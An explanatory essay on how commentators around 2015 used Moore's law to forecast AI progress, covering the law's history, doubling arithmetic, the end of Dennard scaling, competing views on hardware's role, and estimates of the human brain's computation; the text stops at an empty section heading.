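# Moore's law as a measure of AI progress around 2015, and the comparison of computers with the human brain

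## What does Moore's law measure?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a chip is a piece of silicon printed with many transistors and the wires that connect them. The pattern goes back to the early 1960s and is the main reason a phone today outperforms the room-sized computers of that decade.

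Around 2015, many writers used Moore's law to gauge progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Some treated the doubling it describes as a sign of how fast AI was advancing. Others estimated how many operations per second a human brain performs, worked out when an affordable computer would match that figure, and predicted human-level AI at about that date. Both groups applied the growth rate Gordon Moore found for one quantity to a different one. The quantity Moore measured was narrower than most people who cite the law suppose.

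### Moore's two forecasts

In 1965, three years before he cofounded Intel, Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early Californian chipmaker. *Electronics* magazine asked him to forecast the industry's next ten years. Chips were expensive then, and the US military and NASA bought most of them. Moore wanted to persuade everyone else that chips would become the cheap way to build electronics.

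Moore's law began as an argument about cost, and Moore wrote in *Moore's Law at 40* (2006) that it "is really about economics". Putting more components on one chip makes each component cheaper, because they share the same silicon and packaging. Past a certain point, though, defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) estimated that the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip that year, reported that this number had been doubling annually, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. He based this on a line through five data points, the first of them a single transistor from 1959. The count included resistors, diodes and capacitors as well as transistors, and it did not measure how fast a computer would run.

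The forecast was close. It predicted a thousandfold rise, and by 1975 Intel was preparing memory chips with some 32,000 components, half the predicted number. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore broke the growth down by source. Since 1959 the area of the largest chips had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines had packed about 32 times as many components into a given area. Together these explain a 640-fold increase, but the full increase was about 65,000-fold. Moore credited the remaining factor of roughly 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", largely the reduction of wasted space between components. Intel's newest memory design had almost no wasted space left, so Moore expected the doubling to slow to once every two years by the end of the decade. The slowdown began immediately, partly because that memory design failed when stray radiation from the packaging erased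 its bits.

The popular figure of 18 months comes from David House, an Intel executive who concluded from the 1975 revision that computer *performance* would double every 18 months, as Kanellos (2003) recounts in *Moore's Law to rule for another decade*. "House said 18 months, not me," Moore told the conference that Kanellos was covering. He had made the same complaint in *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 *Scientific American* interview with Gibbs. Memory chips did double their transistor counts about every 18 months, because they are simpler to design than processors, as the lithography specialist Chris Mack points out in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. By 2010 these versions were being combined. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, picked out a sentence from *The Economist* that year in which Moore's law meant that processing power and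 storage double, or prices halve, every 18 months.

Moore's law is "an observation and a projection", as Moore put it when Courtland (2015) interviewed him for *The Law That's Not a Law*, and not a law of physics. It held for so long partly because chipmakers believed in it. Moore told Gibbs that companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, and spent accordingly. He estimated that the industry was spending $20 to $30 billion a year on research in 1997. Extending the curve into the future therefore also assumes that someone will keep funding the research.

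### The arithmetic of doubling

If a quantity starts at N0 and doubles every T years, then after t years it stands at

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

Small differences in the assumed doubling time T produce large differences in long-term forecasts, because T is in the exponent. A two-year doubling time gives five doublings in ten years, a 32-fold gain. An 18-month doubling time gives six and two-thirds doublings over the same period, a gain of about 100-fold. The technology columnist Cringely (2013) converted the 18-month doubling time to a hundredfold gain per decade, on the grounds that this figure is easier to think with.

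| Doubling time | Gain in ten years | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (Moore in 1965) | 1,024-fold | 10 |
| 18 months (House) | about 100-fold | 15 |
| 2 years (Moore in 1975) | 32-fold | 20 |
| 2.5 years | 16-fold | 25 |

Over the fifty years from 1965 to 2015, doubling every two years gives an increase of about 34 million times. Doubling every 18 months gives about 11 billion times, which is more than 300 times as much.

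To date a future event, turn the formula around. The time needed to reach a target is

t = T × log2(target/present)

where log2 counts how many doublings separate the two figures. This is the whole calculation behind most dates for matching the brain. Its two inputs behave quite differently. The target enters only through a logarithm, so a tenfold error in it shifts the date by 3.3 doublings: five years at an 18-month doubling time, or a little under seven at two years. The doubling time multiplies the entire wait. If it turns out twice as long as assumed, a forecast of 20 years becomes one of 40. The formula also takes T to be constant, and Moore himself had to change it after ten years.

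### Five quantities under one name

Transistors per chip is the quantity that Moore's law describes. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300. In its account of the law's fiftieth anniversary the Computer History Museum mentions a recent Nvidia graphics chip with over nine billion. That is an increase of nearly four million times, or about 22 doublings in 44 years, which is one every two years almost to the month. (Picking the largest chip at each end flatters the trend a little, but not by much.)

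Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor completes per second, measured in hertz. The 4004 ran at up to 740 kilohertz, and processors today run at a few gigahertz, or a few billion cycles per second.

Neither number measures how much arithmetic a computer does. Engineers measure that in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers stored in a format that handles both very large and very small values. A chip's peak FLOP/s is its clock speed times the number of operations it can start on each tick, summed over all its processing units. A chip with eight units, each running at 3 gigahertz and doing 16 operations per tick, has a peak of 384 billion FLOP/s. Real programs usually reach only part of the peak. Older comparisons with the brain used MIPS, millions of instructions per second, which counts all of a processor's elementary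 steps. Computing capacity has at times grown faster than transistor counts. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* gives a doubling time of 1.5 years for personal computers between 1975 and 2009, which is close to House's figure.

Estimates of how much chip performance has improved vary widely. Fortune (2015) reported that Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said at an anniversary event in May 2015 that the company's chips had improved in performance by a factor of 3,500 since the first ones, and in energy efficiency by a factor of 90,000. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, in *CPU DB*, a Stanford database of processors, put the gain in performance since the 4004 at a factor of more than four million. These figures must be based on different measures, so a growth rate for "computing power" depends heavily on the measure chosen.

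Price-performance is the speed that a fixed sum of money buys, for instance FLOP/s per dollar. It is the relevant measure for when an *affordable* computer will match the brain, and it can stall while transistor counts climb. Conference slides by Thompson (2020) show that, for ordinary microprocessors, the yearly gain in performance per dollar fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. Intel's *Press Kit* describes the law as transistors doubling "with minimal rise in cost", which implies cheaper transistors but not necessarily cheaper speed.

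Unlike the other four, training compute describes a project rather than a machine. It is the total number of operations a developer uses to train an AI model, so it is measured in FLOP rather than FLOP/s, much as distance differs from speed. A developer can increase it tenfold without better chips, by renting ten times as many or running them ten times as long, so it can grow much faster than Moore's law.

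### Why clock speeds stopped rising

For decades, confusing transistor counts with speed did little harm because the two rose together. Thompson's slides show clock speeds rising from 25 megahertz in 1985 to 3 gigahertz in 2002. On the same trend, a processor in 2018 would have run at about 270 gigahertz. Buyers instead got six processing units running at 4 gigahertz.

The good years depended on a rule that the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out in 1974. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains it in detail. In each generation, manufacturers shrank every length on the chip by a factor of about 1.4 and lowered the voltage by the same factor. Twice as many switches then fitted into the same area. Each one switched 1.4 times faster, and each switching used about 2.7 times less energy (1.4 cubed). The chip did far more work but ran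 no hotter, because its power use (the number of switches times their speed times the energy per switching) changed by a factor of 2 × 1.4 ÷ 2.7, or about 1.

Leakage current limited how far designers could lower a chip's voltage. A transistor that is off holds back current with an energy barrier, and lowering the voltage without losing speed means lowering that barrier too. Each 100-millivolt reduction in the barrier lets about ten times as much current leak through. Leakage was negligible when barriers were near 800 millivolts, but by the 90-nanometre generation of chips, in the early 2000s, it had become a noticeable part of a chip's power use, and designers almost stopped lowering the voltage. At a fixed voltage, shrinking a transistor cuts the energy per switching by only 1.4 times. If the clock also keeps speeding up by 1.4 times per generation, heat per unit of area doubles each generation,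 because twice as many transistors fit in the same area (2 × 1.4 ÷ 1.4 = 2).

There was no room for that, because processors were already close to 130 watts, the practical limit for cooling with air. Designers had also been raising clock speeds beyond what the transistors alone allowed, by dividing the work into smaller steps so that each clock cycle could be shorter. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that without such techniques, processors would have been running at only about 500 megahertz. The techniques used extra energy, and the industry gave some of them up.

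Transistors kept shrinking, so chipmakers had more of them each year and used them to put several processing units, or cores, on one chip. According to the National Research Council, doubling the transistors in a single core yields only about 50 percent more performance, whereas adding a second core can double performance if the program splits into parts that run side by side, which many programs do not. In Thompson's figures, the yearly improvement of microprocessors falls from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. Transistor counts kept growing exponentially over the same years. Rupp, in *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, found that AMD's Epyc processors, with 19 billion transistors, still fit the trend. Neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, split very well because most of their work consists of multiplications that do not depend on one another, so they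 lost less than most software when clock speeds stalled.

### The law at fifty

In July 2015, three months after the law's fiftieth anniversary, Krzanich told investors that it had slowed. "Our cadence today is closer to 2.5 years than two," he said, according to Intel's *Q2 FY2015 Earnings Call Transcript* (2015). Intel's last two changes of manufacturing generation had each taken about that long. The company therefore added a third family of processors to its 14-nanometre generation and scheduled the first 10-nanometre chips for the second half of 2017. Krzanich blamed the growing difficulty of printing such small features, which required more and more separate exposures, and said that Intel would "always strive to get back to two years". Doubling every 2.5 years would produce a 16-fold gain over a decade, compared with 32-fold for doubling every two years.

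Krzanich was describing one company's factories, so the statement is weaker evidence about the industry. But the costs Mack described in IEEE Spectrum that spring applied to the whole industry. Over the previous decade, the cost of making a given area of finished silicon had risen about 10 percent a year, while the area of a transistor had shrunk about 25 percent a year. On those figures, transistors were still getting 17 or 18 percent cheaper each year, but rising printing costs were reducing the gain. Mack thought the cost of a transistor might stop falling in 2015. Moore, by then retired, told Courtland that he saw the law "dying here in the next decade or so".

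### The brain, and AI in 2015

The human brain, the other half of the comparison, contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that receive and send electrical signals. A neuron typically has thousands of synapses, the junctions through which it passes signals to other neurons, and the whole brain has between a hundred trillion and a thousand trillion. Each signal is a spike, a brief pulse of voltage that lasts about a millisecond and travels down the neuron's output fibre. When a spike reaches a synapse, it usually triggers the release of chemicals that make the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The strength of this effect varies between synapses and changes with experience, which is a large part of how brains learn. Neurons are slow compared with electronics, but the brain makes up for this by running them all at once. Some neurons fire hundreds of times a second, though the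 average is probably nearer once a second, while a processor's clock ticks billions of times a second.

In 2015, AI was in the early years of a boom in deep learning, which trains artificial neural networks with many layers. Such a network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations, loosely modelled on neurons. It has adjustable numbers called weights in place of synapses, and training adjusts the weights gradually until the outputs are right. In 2012, a deep network trained on two graphics chips won the main image recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. Speech recognition also improved sharply in those years, and by 2015 large technology companies were using both image and speech recognition in their products. Each system still did only one narrow job, and no program could yet beat a top professional at the board game Go. Many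 experts thought that was a decade away, but AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, did it in March 2016.

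## How did commentators around 2015 use Moore's law to describe AI?

The press gave Moore's law a lot of attention when it turned fifty in April 2015. That autumn, Physics Today's *New York Times writer looks across the Moore's law "abyss"* (2015) recounted that Michael Malone of the *Wall Street Journal* had called the law "the heartbeat of the modern world" and predicted that people would still remember "Moore's Era" in a thousand years. AI was in the news in the same months, partly because Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had warned that it might become dangerous.

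Commentators linked Moore's law to AI in contradictory ways. Some credited faster chips with AI's recent improvement, and others used the rate of chip improvement to calculate when AI would catch up with people. Some sceptics took the slowdown in chip improvement as a sign that AI would stall too, while other sceptics thought AI progress depended little on chips.

### Faster computers as the cause

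For its annual question in January 2015, the website Edge.org asked scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. Bart Kosko, a professor of electrical engineering and law at the University of Southern California, gave Moore's law nearly all the credit for recent progress. In *Thinking Machines = Old Algorithms On Faster Computers*, Kosko (2015) wrote that the "real advance has been in the number-crunching power of digital computers", which came from circuit density doubling about every two years. He thought fundamentally new algorithms had contributed nothing.

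Kosko's evidence was the age of two popular algorithms. K-means clustering sorts unlabelled data into groups. It guesses the centre of each group, assigns every data point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps. Programmers have used it since at least the 1960s, and only the size of the problems has changed. Backpropagation is the standard way to train a neural network on labelled examples, such as photographs marked 1 if they contain your face and 0 otherwise. It compares the network's output with the right answer, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly. The name dates from the 1980s, but the algorithm is at least a decade older. Kosko added that both are special cases of expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method that climbs step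 by step towards the nearest peak of probability.

He concluded from this that programs made up of additions and multiplications are unlikely to "suddenly wake up one day and take over the world", and will just recognise richer patterns as computers speed up. Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, started from a similar idea but found the prospect frightening. Altman (2015) suggested in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that human intelligence might emerge from "a small number of algorithms operating with a lot of compute power". He wrote that programs and computing power were both improving exponentially, and that self-improving software would add a further exponential, so progress could look slow and then "go vertical".

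The age of an algorithm is also weak evidence about what made it work. Backpropagation had been around for decades before it could recognise faces, and other Edge contributors disagreed about what had changed in the meantime. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, a digest by a research institute concerned with AI risk, excerpts several of them. The physicist Seth Lloyd recalled that neural network researchers in the 1980s had asked for much larger computers and for millions of handwritten digits to train on instead of thousands, both of which they eventually got. Marti Hearst, a computer scientist, attributed the gains in speech recognition to data, storage and fast networks, and agreed with Kosko that the algorithms were not significantly different. The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagreed, saying that deep learning needed the server farms and the data but, "critically",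 also relied on new scientific innovations.

*Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) reports that Katja Grace compared several areas of computing in 2013 and found that better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much to progress as better hardware. If the two contributions simply add up, hardware accounted for between half and two-thirds of the improvement, well short of what Kosko claimed.

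Brundage, then at Arizona State University, also described how hardware and software affect each other. Faster chips allow larger networks and more training data. New software spreads the work over many machines, which makes it worthwhile to add hardware. A more efficient algorithm can substitute for a faster chip, and vice versa. Faster chips also let researchers run more experiments, so they find better algorithms sooner. Any division of credit between hardware and software is therefore somewhat arbitrary, because some algorithmic progress results from better hardware.

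### Matching the brain as a deadline

Tim Urban used Moore's law to estimate when an affordable computer would match the human brain. In *The AI Revolution*, a long illustrated essay for his blog Wait But Why, Urban (2015) took from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil an estimate that the brain performs about 10^16 (ten quadrillion) calculations per second. He also took Kurzweil's measure of progress, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. By Urban's figures, $1,000 bought a trillionth of the brain's capacity in 1985, a billionth in 1995, a millionth in 2005 and a thousandth, or about ten trillion calculations per second, in 2015. Another thousandfold increase would make an affordable computer equal to the brain by 2025.

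Urban describes Moore's law as a doubling of the world's maximum computing power about every two years, but the thousandfold gain per decade in this series requires a doubling every year. At one doubling every two years, the last factor of a thousand would take 20 years, and parity would arrive in 2035. With the popular figure of 18 months per doubling, it would arrive in 2030. The 2025 date depends on Kurzweil's graph of price-performance, which rises much faster than Moore's law.

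Urban gave separate dates for affordable brain-level hardware and for human-level AI, and based only the first on computing power. He pointed out that the fastest supercomputer of the day, China's Tianhe-2, had already passed the brain at about 34 quadrillion calculations per second. But it had cost $390 million, filled 720 square metres and drew 24 megawatts, whereas a brain runs on 20 watts. He expected that much computing power to be cheap enough by 2025 to be common. He also wrote that "raw computational power alone doesn't make a computer generally intelligent" and that nobody really knew what would. He was confident that some approach would work eventually, such as copying the brain, simulating evolution, or building computers that do AI research on themselves. For the date of human-level AI, he cited a survey of several hundred scientists, whose median answer was 2040.

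In the *Washington Post* in April 2015, the entrepreneur and academic Vivek Wadhwa gave an even shorter deadline, forecasting that smartphones would match us within seven years, by 2022. In a passage that the blog Afflictor reproduced, he began with Kurzweil's 1999 prediction that a $1,000 laptop would match a human brain in processing power and storage by 2023. He wrote that this "appears to be coming true". He described Moore's law as a doubling of processing capability every 18 months, which is House's version, not Moore's.

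Seven years at that rate is fewer than five doublings, or a gain of about 25-fold. For the forecast to work, phones in 2015 would already have needed a twenty-fifth of the brain's power, but by Urban's count even a $1,000 computer had only a thousandth. The two forecasts give similar dates, but they don't support each other much because both writers relied on Kurzweil. If his estimates are wrong, so are both forecasts.

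### The chip slowdown as a brake

John Markoff had reported on Silicon Valley since 1977, mostly for the *New York Times*. In *The Next Wave*, a talk that Edge published in July, Markoff (2015) traced the case for self-aware machines to the exponential improvement of chips. He said of that improvement, "I suddenly discovered it was over," then softened this to "clearly paused". His main evidence was that the price of a transistor had stopped falling two years earlier. He thought that if the improvement had stopped, much of what Silicon Valley expected would not happen, or would happen differently.

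In a *Times* article that September, Markoff (2015) added more reasons for doubt. Besides the flat clock speeds and the longer gaps between chip generations, he cited fears that transistors might be too small to work reliably by the mid-2020s. He also reported that Intel's executives denied that transistor prices had plateaued.

Markoff applied this to AI most directly in April 2016, a month after AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and some in Silicon Valley announced that thinking machines were near. They hoped for the Singularity, when machine intelligence would overtake human intelligence and then pull far ahead. In *When Is the Singularity?*, Markoff (2016) described this idea as "predicated on Moore's Law". Because the law seemed close to stalling, he saw "further evidence that there will be no quick path to thinking machines".

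Markoff disagreed with Urban and Wadhwa about how chips would develop, but like them he treated progress in chips as a guide to the future of AI. If AI can improve for other reasons, such as better algorithms or more spending, a stall in chips is much weaker evidence against further AI progress.

The argument has problems even if the link holds. By the estimate Urban used, Tianhe-2 was already faster than a brain, so if chip progress had ended, brain-scale computers would have been expensive but still possible. The price of a transistor is also a poor measure of the price of the arithmetic neural networks need, because that arithmetic splits so well across many processing units. Kurzweil argued that another technology would take over once silicon reached its limits. Markoff conceded that Kurzweil might be right but saw no sign of it yet.

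Markoff had better evidence, which showed directly what machines could do in 2015 and did not depend on whether transistors were still getting cheaper. He had watched the finals of a robotics contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, where 25 teams had an hour to get a robot through eight tasks, such as driving a vehicle, turning a crank and climbing stairs. Three robots finished. The winner needed about 45 minutes for what Markoff thought a person could do in five, and most of the others failed at opening a door. He granted that deep learning had brought dramatic advances in recognising objects and speech, but he saw no breakthroughs in "planning and thinking".

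The physicist Neil Gershenfeld, who directs MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms, expected a slowdown in AI's own growth. Gershenfeld (2015), in *Yes, But*, another answer to the Edge question, argued that new technologies grow exponentially at first and then level off in an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. A simple example is the logistic curve,

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, r sets the pace and m is the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost identical to an exponential, so early data cannot show where the ceiling is. Gershenfeld thought that limits usually set in at about the time the public notices the growth and begins to make extravagant claims, and that AI had reached this stage. He mentioned three things that had been growing: the size of searchable databases of common-sense facts, the number of layers in a network that can be trained, and the number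 of features that a program can use to classify something. But he gave no data to show that any of them was slowing.

Urban used the same curve to argue the opposite. Following Kurzweil, he described progress as a series of S-curves in which a new technology takes off as the old one levels out. He suggested that the relatively quiet years from 2008 to 2015 might be a lull before another surge. An S-curve is consistent with both arguments, so choosing between them requires knowing what sets the ceiling and whether a successor technology is on the way.

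### Computing power as beside the point

In a post on January 27, 2016, about the state of AI, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who had resolved to build himself an AI assistant that year, disagreed with people who think that as Moore's law makes computing cheaper, "we'll naturally have AIs that surpass human intelligence". CNNMoney's *Mark Zuckerberg says there's nothing to fear from artificial intelligence* (2016) quotes his response: "This is incorrect. We fundamentally do not understand how general learning works."

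Most of the AI of 2016 learned from examples that people had labelled. A system shown enough pictures marked as French bulldogs, for example, learned to recognise the breed. People and animals learn much of what they know without labels, and Zuckerberg thought that AI would need this ability, called unsupervised learning, before it could match us. Nobody knew how to build a general form of it, and he argued that until somebody did, no amount of computing power would produce a machine that can do everything a person can. On this view, faster computers would only speed up the methods researchers already had.

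The science-fiction writer William Hertling replied on his own blog that nobody who knows the subject believes Moore's law will create AI by itself. He compared processors to the engines that made powered flight possible. The Wright brothers succeeded when they did, he argued, because engines had become powerful enough for their weight, and if they had failed, someone else would have flown within a few years. He concluded that Moore's law sets a "cadence" for AI, and that the date when processors catch up with the brain "tells us a great deal about the timing".

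Hertling himself says that the principles of aerodynamics were already well understood when the Wrights flew. This weakens his comparison, because Zuckerberg's complaint was that AI had no established theory of learning that needed only better hardware. The history of flight supports Hertling only if Zuckerberg was wrong about that.

Hertling offered two ways around the missing theory. Some researchers hoped to copy the brain's structure into a computer without fully understanding it. Others expected to invent their own methods. Hertling assumed these would still need roughly as much computation as a brain, because he thought it "hopelessly optimistic" to expect engineers to beat evolution's efficiency by a factor of a million. He may be right, but even a method only a thousand times as efficient as the brain would bring the date forward by 20 years if computing power doubles every two years.

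The factor of a million came from brain simulations. Hertling wrote that the best ones on large supercomputers covered about 1 percent of the brain and ran at a ten-thousandth of its normal speed. Together these leave a gap of a factor of a million, which would take 40 years to close if computing power doubled every two years. Yet Urban wrote that one supercomputer was already three times as fast as the brain. He was using an estimate of how many calculations the brain itself performs, whereas Hertling was using the computing power needed to imitate its cells in software. Both measures can be used to estimate when computers will match the brain, but their results differ by a factor of more than a million.

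Zuckerberg and Hertling disagree less than they appear to, because Hertling argued that computing power is necessary for human-level AI and Zuckerberg denied only that it is enough. If both are right, the date when hardware matches the brain is at best the earliest that human-level AI could arrive, and the actual date depends on discoveries that chip trends can't predict.

A year earlier, Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, had argued from history against relying on computing power. In *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon*, also written for Edge, Marcus (2015) conceded that narrow applications such as chess, route planning and rough translation had advanced exponentially. But he saw "scarcely more than linear progress" in five decades towards "strong AI", meaning machines with the flexibility of a human mind. He thought phone assistants were only modestly better than ELIZA,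 a conversation program from the mid-1960s, despite spectacular improvements in memory and processors since then. "But how many doublings in CPU power would be enough?" he asked Kurzweil and others who were counting on faster machines. He expected more from working out which built-in assumptions evolution gave the human brain, since these let people make sense of the world from very little data.

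Marcus's record of slow progress is hard to reconcile with the view that each doubling brings AI a step closer. It is easier to reconcile with the view that general intelligence only becomes possible once a machine has something close to the brain's power. If so, machines with a billionth or a millionth of that power will both fall short, and fifty years of disappointment are to be expected. Hertling made this point when he compared the sceptics of his day to people judging the prospects of powered flight before 1850. The word "linear" is also a problem because it implies a scale for plotting progress towards strong AI, which Marcus did not have.

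### A familiar number in a field without a measure

Nobody else had a scale for AI progress either. AI researchers had plenty of tests in 2015, but these scored particular tasks, and there is no obvious way to combine a chess rating with an error rate in speech recognition. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) contrasted these tests with tests of general abilities, which were rare. Developers build a specialised system around its task and put a lot of their own knowledge into it, so its score is weak evidence of what else it could learn to do. Hernández-Orallo thought it fair to say that the team behind the chess computer Deep Blue, "with the help of a powerful computer", had beaten Garry Kasparov.

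What counted as AI also kept changing, because people often stop calling a task AI once a machine can do it, which is known as the AI effect. Altman complained that this made the field seem to be getting nowhere, and he called progress towards superhuman machines "difficult to quantify". Brundage found "little formal analysis" of what AI progress consists of, what drives it or how fast it might go. Little had changed by late 2017, when a team led by Stanford University published the first AI Index, an annual collection of data on the field. Gray (2017), writing for the World Economic Forum, quoted its statement that people discussing AI without such data were "flying blind". Even experts had a hard time tracking progress across the field, according to the summary accompanying Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017).

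Moore's law offered a single number that most readers had heard of, with fifty years of data behind it and a simple rule for extending it. Comparisons with the human brain gave the extrapolation an endpoint. It was reasonable to want such a number. Brundage noted that quantitative technology forecasts generally do better than qualitative ones, and that a simple exponential often describes technological progress surprisingly well. He also warned that the right quantity to track is not always easy to find. Moore's law was easy to find, but it tracks progress in chips rather than in AI.

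The comparison reached many readers. By the day Urban published the second part of his essay, readers had shared the first about 22,000 times on social media. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, later named Musk and Zuckerberg among the fans of his blog, though Zuckerberg evidently did not take Moore's law from it as a guide to AI. Nearly 200 people answered the Edge question, and their essays filled a 541-page book. Markoff wrote in September 2015 that many people in Silicon Valley believed in the Singularity with "near religious conviction". He defined it there as the point at which "computing power surpasses human intelligence", which puts operations per second and intelligence on the same scale.

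## How much computing does the human brain do?

Published estimates range from about 10^12 to more than 10^25 operations per second, and the 10^16 that Urban took from Kurzweil is towards the lower end. Engineers can work out a processor's speed from its design because they know what one operation is and how often the chip performs it. The brain has no such unit of operation, since its neurons exchange spikes and chemicals, so anyone estimating its speed in FLOP/s has to judge how much arithmetic would do the same work.

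*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) is the most thorough attempt to answer this question. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task a brain can, given the right software, though a cleverly designed machine might need far less. He compared four methods: counting the brain's signals, scaling up from a part that computers can already imitate, deriving an upper limit from the brain's energy use, and measuring how much information moves within the brain.

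### Counting signals

Most estimates multiply the number of synapses in the brain by how often a spike arrives at each one and by how many operations it takes to reproduce the effect of one spike.

Kurzweil got 10^16 calculations per second by assuming 10^11 neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections in total. A connection needs about five milliseconds to reset, so it can act 200 times a second, which gives 2 × 10^16. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes a figure from his 2005 book of 10^26 calculations per second for all living people, which is the same estimate multiplied by roughly ten billion people.

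The weak point in Kurzweil's estimate is the figure of 200 per second, which is how often a synapse could act rather than how often it does. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spike per second, mainly because spikes use energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the brain's energy supply limits neurons in the cortex, its folded outer layer, to an average of about 0.16 spikes per second. At 1.8 per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Direct recordings often give higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. If Kurzweil had used one spike per second and kept his other numbers, his answer would have been 10^14, or 200 times lower.

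With Carlsmith's inputs, the calculation is:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second

10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second × 1 to 100 FLOP each = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The low value of one FLOP per spike comes from the simplest account of a synapse, in which a computer only has to add the synapse's strength to the next neuron's voltage. In reality, a spike's effect builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for this, and Carlsmith rounds up to 100 to leave room for other complications.

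The same allowance has to cover learning. Nobody knows what rule the brain uses to adjust its synapses, but the candidates neuroscientists favour need fairly little computation. In the simplest, a synapse strengthens or weakens depending on the activity of the two neurons it connects, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Backpropagation takes about as much computation again as running the network. Slower changes, such as the growth of new neurons, are too rare to add much.

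Carlsmith also considers signals that don't travel through ordinary synapses. Neurons release neuropeptides, larger molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid and affect whole groups of cells, but a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of them. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are about as numerous as neurons and seem to do some information processing, though each uses only about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron. Carlsmith guesses that none of this raises the total much, largely because computational neuroscientists treat spikes as the main carrier of information. He accepts that they may do so partly because spikes are easier to measure.

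The calculation counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. This less obvious assumption affects the total more than any of the three inputs. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, each synapse is updated 1,000 times per second instead of at most once, and the total rises to between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Carlsmith thinks it is reasonable to skip idle synapses because the extra updates seem to reflect a limitation of current software and chips rather than something the brain's tasks require.

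### Inside a single neuron

A neuron also combines its inputs and either fires or stays silent. Neuroscientists have many models of this step, and the choice of model affects the total more than anything else in the calculation. For 10^11 neurons, Carlsmith's example models give totals that differ by eight orders of magnitude.

| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
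| Unit of an artificial neural network, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model, two simple equations | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the currents through the cell membrane | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |
| Deep network that imitates a detailed simulation of a neuron | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |

Carlsmith treats the Hodgkin–Huxley model as the high end of his range. He thinks a substantial share, perhaps a majority, of computational neuroscientists with a view on the matter would consider it more than enough. The last row comes from work by David Beniaguev and colleagues, who began with a very detailed computer simulation of a large neuron from the cortex. They fed it random inputs and trained neural networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. Accurate predictions required a network with seven layers. When they removed the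 simulated neuron's NMDA receptors, one of its receptor types, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was sufficient.

The complexity seems to come from the dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives most of its input. Inputs that arrive close together on one branch can amplify each other, and a branch can produce its own spikes. In one set of recordings from living animals, the dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as the cell body. Simple models treat dendrites as wires that carry signals to the cell body.

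Beniaguev's result is the best evidence for a very high figure, but it is an upper limit on one neuron's complexity, and the researchers expected that a smaller network might be enough. They also tested their networks against a simulated neuron receiving random input, not a real one in a working brain. Moreover, the computation needed to predict something is a poor guide to how much it can compute. As Carlsmith points out, a hurricane cannot do the work of the supercomputer that it can take to forecast it. To test what a neuron can compute, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a single living neuron a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that simple models miss most of what neurons do.

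Dario Amodei, who was then advising Open Philanthropy, gave a reason to think dendrites add less computation. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies one nonlinear function, such as a threshold, that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If the neuron instead has ten branches that each add up 100 inputs and apply their own function before the cell body combines the ten results, the total is 10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10, or 1,120 FLOP, only about 11 percent more. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more branches than inputs, which limits the increase to about 11-fold. But the argument only works if the inputs are recalculated as often as the branches. If a computer has to update every branch each millisecond but handles synapses only when a spike arrives, hundreds of branches could raise the total a hundredfold or more.

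A small output can require a lot of computation. Carlsmith's example is a number about 800 bits long that took computers roughly 900 years of processor time to factor. This counts against an argument some experts made to Carlsmith, that a neuron can't be doing anything very complicated because it receives and sends so little information. The same argument could be made about whole people. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argued in the journal *Neuron* in 2025 that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in around a billion.

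### The case for 10^21

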